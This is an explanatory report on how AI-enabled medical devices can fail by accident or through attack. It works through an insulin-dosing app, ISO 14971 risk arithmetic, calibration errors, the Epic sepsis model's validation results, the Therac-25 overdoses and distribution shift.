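# Accident risks and adversarial risks in AI-enabled medical devices

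## AI-enabled medical devices and the terms used for their risks

An AI-enabled medical device is a regulated medical product, hardware or software, in which a learned model performs part of the medical function. A learned model is a program that gets its behavior from example data instead of rules a programmer wrote. Examples of these devices include software that alerts a stroke team to a suspected blocked artery on a CT scan, a scanner that uses a model to remove noise from its own images, and a phone app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes.

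AI-enabled medical devices can harm patients by accident, for example when a sensor wears out or a model is used on patients unlike those in its training data. They can also harm patients when somebody interferes with them, such as by feeding the software false measurements. Safety engineers have long had terms for how a fault leads to an injury, and many of these terms also apply to deliberate interference.

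### What counts as an AI-enabled device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an FDA draft guidance for manufacturers whose text the consulting firm Innolitics reproduces, defines an AI-enabled device as one with at least one software function that meets the legal definition of a medical device and uses one or more AI models to achieve its purpose. The Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that the agency has authority only over software functions that meet this legal definition, so it has no authority over a model that a hospital uses for billing.

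Regulators distinguish software as a medical device from software in a medical device. Software as a medical device serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, a definition given in the FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* and agreed on by an international forum of regulators. Software in a medical device is integral to a piece of hardware. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each: d-Nav, which predicts insulin doses and can run on an ordinary phone, and GI Genius, an endoscopy module sold as hardware and software together.

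The distinction affects which parts of the system the manufacturer controls. The maker of a standalone app does not make the phone, and another company updates the phone's operating system. Standalone software may also depend on another company's measuring equipment. IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes, uses pictures from a camera that comes with a PC running Windows 7. Mitra and colleagues point out that this operating system has known security weaknesses. Products that combine hardware and software can still depend on other equipment, as GI Genius does on the video from an endoscope camera.

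Devices also differ in how much a person reviews their output before it affects a patient. The FDA describes a spectrum from assistive to autonomous in its digital health glossary. For example, assistive software shows a radiologist where an abnormality might be, while autonomous software picks out normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist.

### The US list of devices

The FDA lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorized in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. In October 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, with decisions dated from September 1995 to June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them (76.2%), cardiovascular medicine for 154 and neurology for 73. Clinical chemistry, the category for glucose management systems,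 has nine. Yearly authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

Most devices on the list are standalone software. RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory professionals, reported that researchers classed 664 of the 903 devices on the list in August 2024 (73.5%) as purely software. The rest were physical devices containing AI software. Alshahrani counted 399 entries in the newer list under the product codes for imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. The AI in these machines typically helps build the image or position the patient and gives no separate diagnosis. Radiographers may therefore be less aware of it, although nobody has studied this directly.

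These totals have several limitations. Each entry is one authorization, so a new version of an old product can appear as a new entry. Alshahrani estimated that the 1,614 entries correspond to 1,195 distinct devices. The FDA finds entries mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. It also adds devices late. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) used a count that ran to December 5, 2025, whereas the later version of the list has 1,433 decisions dated to the end of that year. Finally, an authorization shows that a company may sell a device, not how many patients it is used on.

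*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that no device on the list used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. However, devices are moving closer to these technologies. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) includes a 2026 clearance for triage software from the company Aidoc that uses a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

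### How most devices reach the market

Almost all of these products reached the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new product must have the same intended use. Its technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, in the FDA wording quoted by IntuitionLabs. Alshahrani counted 96.2% of the list, or 1,553 entries, as 510(k) clearances. Another 40 entries went through De Novo classification, for new devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate, and 21 through premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness for high-risk devices. A De Novo device can then serve as a predicate. In 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for stroke-alert software, creating a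 product code under which it has since cleared 85 more submissions.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, see a weakness in the 510(k) procedure because it does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. The predicate may itself have had little clinical testing, so small increases in risk can add up over generations of products. Alshahrani replies in effect that 510(k) is the normal route for moderate-risk devices of every sort and that its dominance is not by itself a sign of weak oversight. That is fair, but the risk is still hard to estimate. Lunde found that researchers had evaluated only 3 of 1,357 devices on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. For most devices, estimates of the chance of injury therefore have to rely on engineering judgment and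 experience in use.

### An example: an app that recommends insulin doses

Insulin lowers the amount of glucose in the blood. Too little leaves glucose high, which does damage over time and can become an emergency. Too much can push glucose so low that the patient becomes confused, loses consciousness or dies. An app that recommends the wrong dose can therefore injure a patient who takes that dose.

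The example here is a simplified app modeled on Mitra and colleagues' description of d-Nav. The app receives readings from either a meter that tests a drop of blood or a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the skin. The patient may type the reading into their phone, or a cloud service that links the sensor's account to the app may send it automatically. The app combines the reading with earlier readings and doses and passes them to a learned model, which may run on the phone or on the manufacturer's servers. The model calculates a dose, and the phone displays it. The patient's physician has a separate view of the same data.

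The patient then looks at the number, decides whether to accept it, and injects. The body responds, and the next measurement reflects that response, so the chain forms a loop. The next reading may reveal an error in the previous one, or the error may persist if the same sensor keeps producing it.

The human step distinguishes this app from an automated insulin delivery system, in which a controller sends commands straight to a pump. Mitra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the automated systems then on the market did not use machine learning, though they expect some to adopt it. They chose glucose management for their security analysis partly because patients use these products without continuous medical supervision, and partly because they connect to equipment from many brands.

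### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, distinguishes between hazards, hazardous situations and harm. A hazard is a potential source of injury. A hazardous situation is one in which a patient is exposed to a hazard. Harm is the injury itself.

In the insulin example, the hazard is an excessive dose recommendation. The software may be able to produce one for years without doing so. A hazardous situation arises when a patient with normal glucose sees such a recommendation and is about to act on it. Harm occurs if the patient injects the dose and their blood glucose falls dangerously. The patient may still avoid harm by noticing that the dose is twice the usual one, or by feeling unwell after injecting it and eating something sugary in time.

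The standard's guidance accordingly splits the probability of harm into two factors:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs. P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation, once it has occurred, leads to harm.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose 10,000 people use the app and each receives about 1,000 recommendations a year, a little under three a day. Suppose one recommendation in 100,000 is dangerously large. The chance that a given user meets at least one in a year is then about 1,000 ÷ 100,000, so P1 is 0.01. Suppose also that one in twenty of these situations ends in severe low blood glucose, meaning that the patient needs another person's help. P2 is 0.05, and

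0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or five cases for every 10,000 users in a year. The manufacturer should expect about 100 hazardous situations annually and about five severe injuries.

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. One hazardous situation can lead to harms of several severities, each with its own P2. If 40% of the same situations cause a mild episode and 0.1% cause a death, the manufacturer should expect about 40 mild episodes a year and one death in ten years, in addition to the five severe injuries. There is no obvious way to combine these into a single number, and the manufacturer has to set criteria in advance for how much of each is acceptable.

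The split also shows where a safeguard acts. A software limit that blocks four out of five excessive recommendations before they reach the screen cuts P1 to 0.002 and severe injuries from five a year to one. A glucose alarm that wakes a sleeping patient lowers P2 without changing P1. Users also affect P2. A patient who compares each dose with the previous one is better protected than a patient who stopped checking because the app had always been right, so P2 can rise even when the software stays the same.

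### Accidents and attacks

An accident is a harmful or potentially harmful failure that nobody intended, whatever its cause. An attack is a deliberate act meant to make a device fail, stop, mislead people or disclose data, and adversarial risk is the risk of such acts. If a technician deliberately installs an update without knowing that it is faulty, the resulting failure is an accident because nobody meant to bring it about.

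An accident and an attack can lead to the same hazardous situation. Suppose the patient's glucose is 90 milligrams per deciliter, a normal value, but the app receives a reading of 250. A failing sensor could produce that reading, and so could an intruder who takes over the account linking the sensor to the app and sends fabricated measurements through it, a technique called false data injection. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it recommends the same excessive dose.

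A single defect can create both accident risks and adversarial risks. Lin and colleagues list a recall (a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product on the market) of an AI-enabled device that logged a blood glucose reading twice because of a software fault. An app that accepts the same reading twice without a check might also accept a copy that somebody sent on purpose. If so, the missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has.

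The table follows the insulin app's chain and gives examples of what could enter at each link.

| Link | By accident | By attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or meter | The sensor drifts and reads too high | Someone tampers with the sensor or its signal |
| Transfer to the app | The patient mistypes a reading, or one arrives late | An intruder injects false readings |
| Phone | A system update stops the app from working | Malicious software changes the stored data |
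| Cloud service | An outage cuts off new readings | An extortionist encrypts the data, or an intruder alters it |
| Model | The patient differs from those in the training data | Someone corrupts the training data or the model's settings |
| Recommendation | The display shows an old dose as a new one | Malicious software changes the number on the screen |
| Person | The patient misreads the dose or injects twice | A fake message persuades the patient to take more |
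| Patient's body | Exercise or illness changes the need for insulin | No direct way in through the software; the effects of earlier interference appear here |

Where a fault occurs in this chain affects how many people it reaches. A worn-out sensor affects one patient, while a fault in the shared model can affect everyone who uses the app. The same is true of attacks. Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, point out that an adversary who taints the training data could cause wrong diagnoses or treatment wherever the finished model is in use. They also cite a ransomware attack (one in which criminals lock up data to demand payment) on the cloud services of the company Elekta, which affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities.

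Evidence about such attacks falls into four grades of strength: a laboratory demonstration, a known vulnerability, an attack that happened, and harm to a patient. The Elekta case is an attack that happened. It disrupted treatment, which is serious, but the disruption alone does not establish that a patient was injured. The evidence on false data injection is weaker. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 AI-enabled devices, including d-Nav, and judged 11 to be susceptible, with possible consequences from loss of vision to death. They based this on an analysis of the models, known weaknesses, and possible routes of attack through connected equipment. Their finding is evidence of vulnerability, and the deaths are projections of what a wrong output could cause.

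## Miscalibration and wrong outputs, the errors AI devices share with older instruments

The insulin app starts from a glucose reading, which can be wrong even when the software works as intended. Thermometers, scales and laboratory analyzers have the same problem. A learned model can add a second kind of error by predicting risks that do not match how often the event happens. People call both problems miscalibration, but they need different remedies.

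### Errors in measurement

Instrument calibration is the agreement between what a device measures and the true value. A simple formula covers the main ways in which it can fail:

reading = offset + gain × true value + noise

A perfect instrument has an offset of 0, a gain of 1 and no noise. An offset shifts every reading by the same amount, so a glucose sensor with an offset of 20 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) shows 110 when the true value is 90, and 220 when it is 200. A gain error grows with the quantity being measured, so a sensor with a gain of 1.1 shows 99 when the true value is 90, and 220 when it is 200. Because both sensors show 220 at a true value of 200, a technician who tests only at that level cannot tell which fault is present. This is why laboratories usually check an instrument at two or more levels.

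Noise pushes readings up or down at random. Averaging several readings reduces noise but does not correct an offset or gain error. Either error can change slowly as a sensor ages, which engineers call drift.

To see how an offset becomes a wrong dose, take the sum that many people with diabetes use to bring high glucose back to a target:

correction dose = (reading − target) ÷ correction factor

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose. Suppose the target is 100 mg/dL, the factor is 40 and the true glucose is 180. The right dose is 2 units. If the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, it shows 200, and the calculated dose is 2.5 units. The extra half unit lowers glucose by another 20, so the patient ends up at about 80 instead of 100.

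A value of 80 is still safe, but the same sensor can do more harm in other circumstances. A patient whose true glucose is 65, which is already low, sees 85 and has no reason to eat. An app that adjusts doses until the readings settle at 100 will hold true glucose at 80 for as long as the sensor lasts, or at 60 if the offset is 40. A learned model may not contain this formula, but if it has learned to recommend more insulin for higher glucose, it will also do so for a falsely high reading.

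### A biased laboratory test

In October 2026 the FDA put a conventional blood test, HemosIL AcuStar HIT-IgG (PF4-H), in its most serious class of recall because it could give false negatives. The test detects antibodies linked to heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT), an immune reaction to the blood thinner heparin that can cause dangerous clots. A patient with HIT who gets a false negative may stay on heparin, which increases the risk of clots.

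Newsroom America's *FDA Flags Most Serious Class of Recall for HemosIL AcuStar HIT-IgG (PF4-H)* (2026) relays the FDA's notice. The manufacturer, Werfen, confirmed that results from four lots (production batches) were 20–35% too low, and one customer complaint described an average error of 47%. Laboratories report a result below 1.00 unit per milliliter as negative. If a lot reads 35% low, a sample with a true value of 1.40 comes out at 0.91, and the patient appears not to have the antibodies. Every sample with a true value between 1.00 and about 1.54 would be a false negative, while samples with higher values would still test positive.

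Laboratories routinely check for such errors by running calibrators, samples of known value that set the scale, and then controls to confirm that results fall in the expected range. The clearance text that Innolitics reproduces describes lot-specific calibrators and two controls, one on each side of the cut-off. But according to the recall notice, routine calibration and quality control may not reliably reveal the bias. Werfen has not yet found the cause. One possible explanation is that the calibrators and controls contain a manufactured antibody while patients' antibodies vary, so a faulty reagent might react normally to the manufactured antibody but weakly to patients' antibodies.

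Other faults are easier to catch because they show up in routine checks. In October 2021 the same manufacturer recalled a clotting reagent after customers reported imprecise results and out-of-range controls, according to the FDA recall record. Another company's test for HIT antibodies has also produced false negatives. The FDA record of its December 2025 recall describes a defect that could turn a whole strip of samples negative.

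Werfen had reported no serious injuries or deaths from the AcuStar problem as of September 3, 2026. The test's approved use offers some protection, since it specifies that physicians should not rule out HIT with this test alone (Innolitics, *HemosIL AcuStar HIT-IgG(PF4-H), HemosIL AcuStar HIT Controls*). In ISO 14971 terms, the bias raises P1, the chance of a hazardous situation, and a physician who also considers the platelet count and the patient's symptoms lowers P2, the chance that the situation leads to harm.

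### Probability calibration

The HIT test measures a concentration, but many learned models estimate a risk, such as a 20% chance that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Probability calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match how often the event occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 20% will develop sepsis.

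To check this, researchers sort patients into groups by predicted risk and plot the share of each group who had the event against the group's average prediction. The result is a calibration curve. For a well-calibrated model the points lie along the diagonal, and points below it mean that the model overstates risk. Researchers often summarize the curve with two numbers, an intercept and a slope, by fitting this equation to the data:

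log-odds of the event = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

The odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Perfect calibration means an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intercept corresponds to an instrument's offset and the slope to its gain. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.69, the true odds are half the predicted odds, so patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of about 11%. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, often because the model has fitted its training data too closely. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 25%.

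Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number, the average gap between prediction and outcome:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |o_b − p_b|

N is the total number of patients, n_b the number in group b, o_b the share of that group who had the event, and p_b the group's average predicted risk. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% for 800 patients, and 40 of them (5%) have the event. It predicts an average risk of 50% for another 200, and 60 of them (30%) have it. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

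Expected calibration error (ECE) is convenient but easy to misread. It depends on how researchers group patients by predicted risk, and errors in opposite directions within a group can cancel out. A low ECE also does not make a model useful. A model that gives every patient the hospital's average risk can have an ECE near zero, yet it cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

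The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the usual measure of how well a model distinguishes patients who have a condition from those who don't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three patients have true risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and a model predicts 5%, 10% and 20%. The model ranks them correctly, so its AUROC is the same as with the true risks, but every prediction is half what it should be. If the hospital treats everyone above 15%, the second patient goes untreated despite a true risk of 20%.

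*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model that was developed for primary care patients and then tested on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. The fuller version of the model ranked patients by risk well, with an AUROC of 0.84. However, the model understated their risk, as 163 of the patients had sepsis, 1.5 times as many as it predicted.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a result

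A device that gives a yes-or-no answer has a similar weakness. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag. The chance that a flagged patient has the disease, called the positive predictive value, also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, so it cannot be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone.

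Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and that the device examines 1,000 patients.

| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or about 16% |

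A manufacturer might test its device in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, and a hospital might then use it to screen patients of whom 2% have it. Most of the positive results at the hospital would be wrong, even though the device hasn't changed. Doctors who trust them will order unnecessary tests or treatment, and doctors who learn to distrust them may dismiss the correct ones. The same arithmetic applies to any diagnostic test, whether or not it uses a learned model.

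The table keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed when the patients change, but in practice they often change too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals. Among patients under 34, 22.9% of alerts were right, compared with 13.7% among patients over 69, even though sepsis occurred in 0.7% of the younger group's hospitalizations and 7.0% of the older group's. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups, alerts would have been more reliable in the older one. But the model wrongly flagged about 32% of the older patients without sepsis and under 1% of the younger ones, perhaps because older patients have more illnesses that resemble early sepsis. Adjusting for how common a condition is therefore isn't enough to predict a model's performance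 at one hospital from its performance at another.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The model in the Boston study is the second version of one that became well known for performing poorly outside the developer's own tests. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic supplied it as part of the record software without FDA authorization, so it was not a regulated medical device. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. The case still matters for AI-enabled devices because regulated products can make the same errors.

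In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The hospitalizations took place between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, and its calibration was poor.

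Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which do not precisely record whether and when a patient became ill. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that hospitals could reduce false alarms by choosing a higher alert threshold. A higher threshold would do that, but it would also miss more cases, and it does not answer the main criticism because AUROC already takes every possible threshold into account.

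Later studies found similar results elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

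Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that one flaw in the original was its use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect infection, so an alert based on the order gives them little new information. The new version addresses this and other criticisms, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

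The 2026 study ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new version. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it was better at every site. That is a substantial improvement. Two problems remain:

- Most alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis.
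- The same score means different things in different places. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A threshold of 25 at both would catch fewer than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The results therefore do not cover some of the patients who become ill fastest.

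Epic's sepsis score is easy to misread. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes Epic's description of the original output as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis". The new version's score runs from 0 to 100, but Tuttle and colleagues note that it is not an absolute probability, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk.

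Tuttle and colleagues also found that performance depended heavily on how they measured it. They used the untuned version, which ran without showing clinicians its scores. When they judged each hospitalization by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what clinicians experience, since they receive alerts one at a time. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the workload, but an early false alert could then silence a later one that mattered. When the Boston team simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53.

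None of these studies measured injuries. They show that the models produced many wrong outputs in ordinary hospital use, but not how many patients received late or unnecessary treatment as a result.

### What carries over from older practice

Many of the methods laboratories use to deal with measurement error also work for the sensors and scanners that supply data to a learned model. A laboratory can correct an inaccurate instrument using a reference standard, a material or object with a known value. In a safety notice about heparin tests, Instrumentation Laboratory, a Werfen company, issued corrected values for its calibrators and told laboratories to recalibrate every instrument and rerun the controls. Similarly, a hospital can check a CT scanner with a test object of known density.

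Error limits for older instruments also matter for AI devices that use their readings. ISO 15197, the international standard for home glucose meters, requires at least 95% of readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value when glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% at higher levels. A reading 20 mg/dL too high is outside the limit at a true value of 90 but inside it at 180, where the limit is 27. The developer of a dosing model needs to know this because the model will regularly receive errors of that size from meters that meet the standard.

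Quality control methods for older instruments only partly work for AI devices. A hospital can run the same stored scans through the software after each update and confirm that the outputs have not changed unexpectedly. This can reveal a broken or altered program, but it reveals little about how the software will perform on new patients. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) points out that a chest X-ray model cleared in 2020 could give substantially different outputs in 2025 just because the patients or imaging equipment are different.

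Older instruments can also be less accurate for some groups of patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite evidence that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, more often miss low oxygen in Black patients. A model that takes an oximeter reading as input can inherit this error. Researchers can measure the oximeter's error directly by comparing its reading with a blood sample from the same patient.

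A predicted risk has no reference comparable to a calibrator containing exactly 1.00 unit per milliliter, because each patient either develops sepsis or does not. A hospital can check the prediction only across many patients. Even among 100 patients with a correctly predicted risk of 20%, chance alone could easily produce from 12 to 28 cases. The patients must also resemble those on whom the hospital will use the model, so no single set of reference cases can recalibrate it for every population.

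A hospital can collect outcomes from its own patients and refit the intercept and slope, or retune the whole model as Epic now allows. This takes time when the disease is rare, since 1,000 patients at 2% prevalence include only 20 cases. The model's alerts can also distort the outcome data. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis based partly on orders for antibiotics and cultures, so an alert that prompted a doctor to place those orders could make the model appear more accurate than it is. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which makes a large distortion less likely at those four health systems.

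## How software, learned models and network connections add new ways to fail

An AI-enabled medical device can fail because of a fault in the software around the model, a change in patients since the model was trained, or a fault in the network connection that carries the data. A hospital can't fix these problems by recalibrating a drifting sensor or refitting a badly calibrated model. Some of them are much older than AI-enabled devices, and the best-documented case is a radiation machine from the 1980s that had no learned model.

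### Defects in every copy

Mechanical parts usually fail because they wear out, so technicians can replace them on a schedule. Two identical pumps rarely fail on the same day because they wear at different rates. Code does not wear out, but a programming defect is in every copy from the day of release and stays harmless until someone happens to create the conditions that trigger it. Replacement and backup units running the same code have the same defect and will fail under the same conditions.

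A defective program can therefore look safe for a long time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one treatment in 10,000 includes the triggering conditions. A clinic that gives 10,000 treatments has about a 37% chance of never meeting them:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

Eleven clinics with the same machine and workload should expect about eleven occurrences in total. Most will see two or fewer, too few to reveal a pattern unless someone collects the reports from all of them.

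### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumors with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray mode needed a far stronger electron beam because a target in the beam's path converted only part of the energy into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode, and a computer controlled both the turntable and the beam. The machine was dangerous if the beam was set for X-rays while the turntable was set for electrons.

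Clinics installed eleven of these machines. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, documented six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, all of them massive overdoses, some fatal. Two happened at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, and investigators traced them to this sequence:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, filled in the rest of the prescription and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program that handled the keyboard marked data entry as complete.
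2. Another part of the software looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over.
4. The magnet routine was supposed to notice such edits, but it checked for them only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared the flag after its first pass. It missed any later edit.
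5. A separate task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The screen showed an electron treatment and the message "beam ready". The beam settings were still those for X-rays, and nothing in the software compared them with the turntable's position.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time.

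The first Tyler patient, in March 1986, should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and showed a dose far below the one prescribed. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as usual. Engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the error, and the center put it back into service. In April a second patient received an overdose and died three weeks later. The first patient died of complications five months after the March overdose.

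The center's physicist and the operator then found the cause by repeating her keystrokes until they could produce the message at will, which required typing fast. The center had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years before the first accident. In that time the operator had become quicker at editing, which raised the chance of triggering the defect even though the code had not changed.

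An older model, the Therac-20, had the same defect. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that the machine's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. The students were editing prescriptions in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of that hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, which made the defect lethal.

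AECL's safety analysis could not have revealed this. Its 1983 fault tree, a diagram of how component failures could combine into an accident, left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It also assumed that software does not degrade through wear, which is true but does not rule out defects present from the start. The analysis gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a switch and modified it. It told users that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more accidents followed.

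The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different software flaw. The beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for using a light to align the patient, and AECL's measurements suggested a dose of 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. After the accidents in Tyler, AECL had first told clinics to disable the key that moved the cursor up, which did not protect against this flaw. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing individual bugs does not make a system safe, since almost any complex program will behave unexpectedly under some conditions. They place more emphasis on the overall design, including protection that does not depend on the software.

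That advice has had limited effect. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson wrote that software still often replaces hardware backups in medical devices and often controls those that remain. In the insulin app, code separate from the model could enforce a maximum dose as an independent safeguard. This would block many dangerous recommendations, whatever their cause. However, if that code runs on the same phone and reads the same stored data as the model, one fault could still disable both or give both wrong data.

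### Models without a written specification

Investigators eventually identified the flag that caused the Tyler overdoses, but a learned model can give a dangerous output without containing any comparable mistake. The model consists of thousands or millions of numbers rather than written rules that someone could inspect. An automatic procedure adjusted those numbers until the outputs matched the training examples closely enough. The program may run exactly as built and still be wrong about a patient, because the examples did not cover that kind of patient or because something has changed since they were collected.

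This also makes it harder to say what counts as a malfunction. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, ask whether a device has malfunctioned if it gives an 80% chance of a disease to a patient who turns out not to have it. As with any predicted risk, only results from many patients could answer this, and individual doctors may never see enough of them.

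### Covariate shift and concept drift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. When the difference develops over time, it is called drift. The two main kinds correspond to the two factors in this equation:

P(inputs and outcome) = P(inputs) × P(outcome, given the inputs)

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. Babic and colleagues imagine a glucose monitoring system trained on obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. Diabetes might be equally common in both groups, but the model would receive combinations of age and weight that were rare or absent in its training data.

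This causes errors even if the underlying relationship hasn't changed, because a model only approximates that relationship, and does so best where it had plenty of data. Suppose the true risk of a complication doubles with every ten years of age, from 2% at 50 to 4% at 60, 8% at 70 and 16% at 80. A developer with data only on patients aged 50 to 60 could fit a straight line to them almost perfectly. For an 80-year-old, that line predicts 8%, half the true risk.

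In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their risk changes. If a new drug halves the rate of the complication, a patient with the same age and laboratory results now has half the risk, and a model trained on earlier patients will overestimate it. Adding more data from before the drug was introduced would not help. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool developed in New York and moved to California, where the most common chronic conditions are different. This is concept drift if patients with the same characteristics face different risks in the two states. Otherwise, the difference may be only a change in the mix of patients.

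Covariate shift and concept drift often occur together. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a patient with no recent office visits was often fairly healthy. When clinics moved appointments to telephone and video, many more patients had no office visits (covariate shift), and the lack of visits became a weaker sign of good health (concept drift).

### Drift in the Veterans Health Administration

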